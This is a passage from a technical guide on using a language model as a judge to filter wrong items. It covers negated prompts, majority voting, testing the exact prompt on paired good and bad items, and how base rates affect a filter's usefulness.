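Repeating the negated question has a similar limit. If a model misses the negation at random 30% of the time, taking the majority answer from three attempts lowers the error rate to 22%. If it misses the negation more than half the time, voting makes the filter worse, and if it always misses it on the same items, repetition changes nothing. In earlier tests, warning the model in the prompt to watch for negation helped only slightly.

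### Testing the exact prompt

Small changes in wording can shift a judge's verdicts a lot, so a developer has to test the exact prompt that the filter will use. These effects are well documented, but the following procedure for filters is an inference from them.

The developer collects items already known to be correct or wrong and, where possible, pairs each wrong item with a corrected version. The model then judges both under the plain and the negated wording. For each wording, the developer calculates the share of good items and the share of wrong items that the filter flags. With 100 pairs, a filter that catches 66 wrong items instead of 90 would stand out, because chance typically moves such a count by only 3 to 5 items.

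The wrong items in the test set should be the model's own mistakes. Invented errors are easier to write, but the results of Jiang, Kumaran and Jin and their colleagues all suggest that they would make the filter look better than it is. The set should also include some errors of kinds the prompt doesn't mention, since a judge may find mainly the kinds it has been told to expect.

The developer should apply the filter's measured flag rates to the real mix of good and wrong items. A filter that flags 90% of wrong items and 10% of good ones works well when one item in ten is wrong. If only one in a hundred is wrong, the same filter discards 9 wrong items and 99 good ones from every thousand, and keeping every item may be better.
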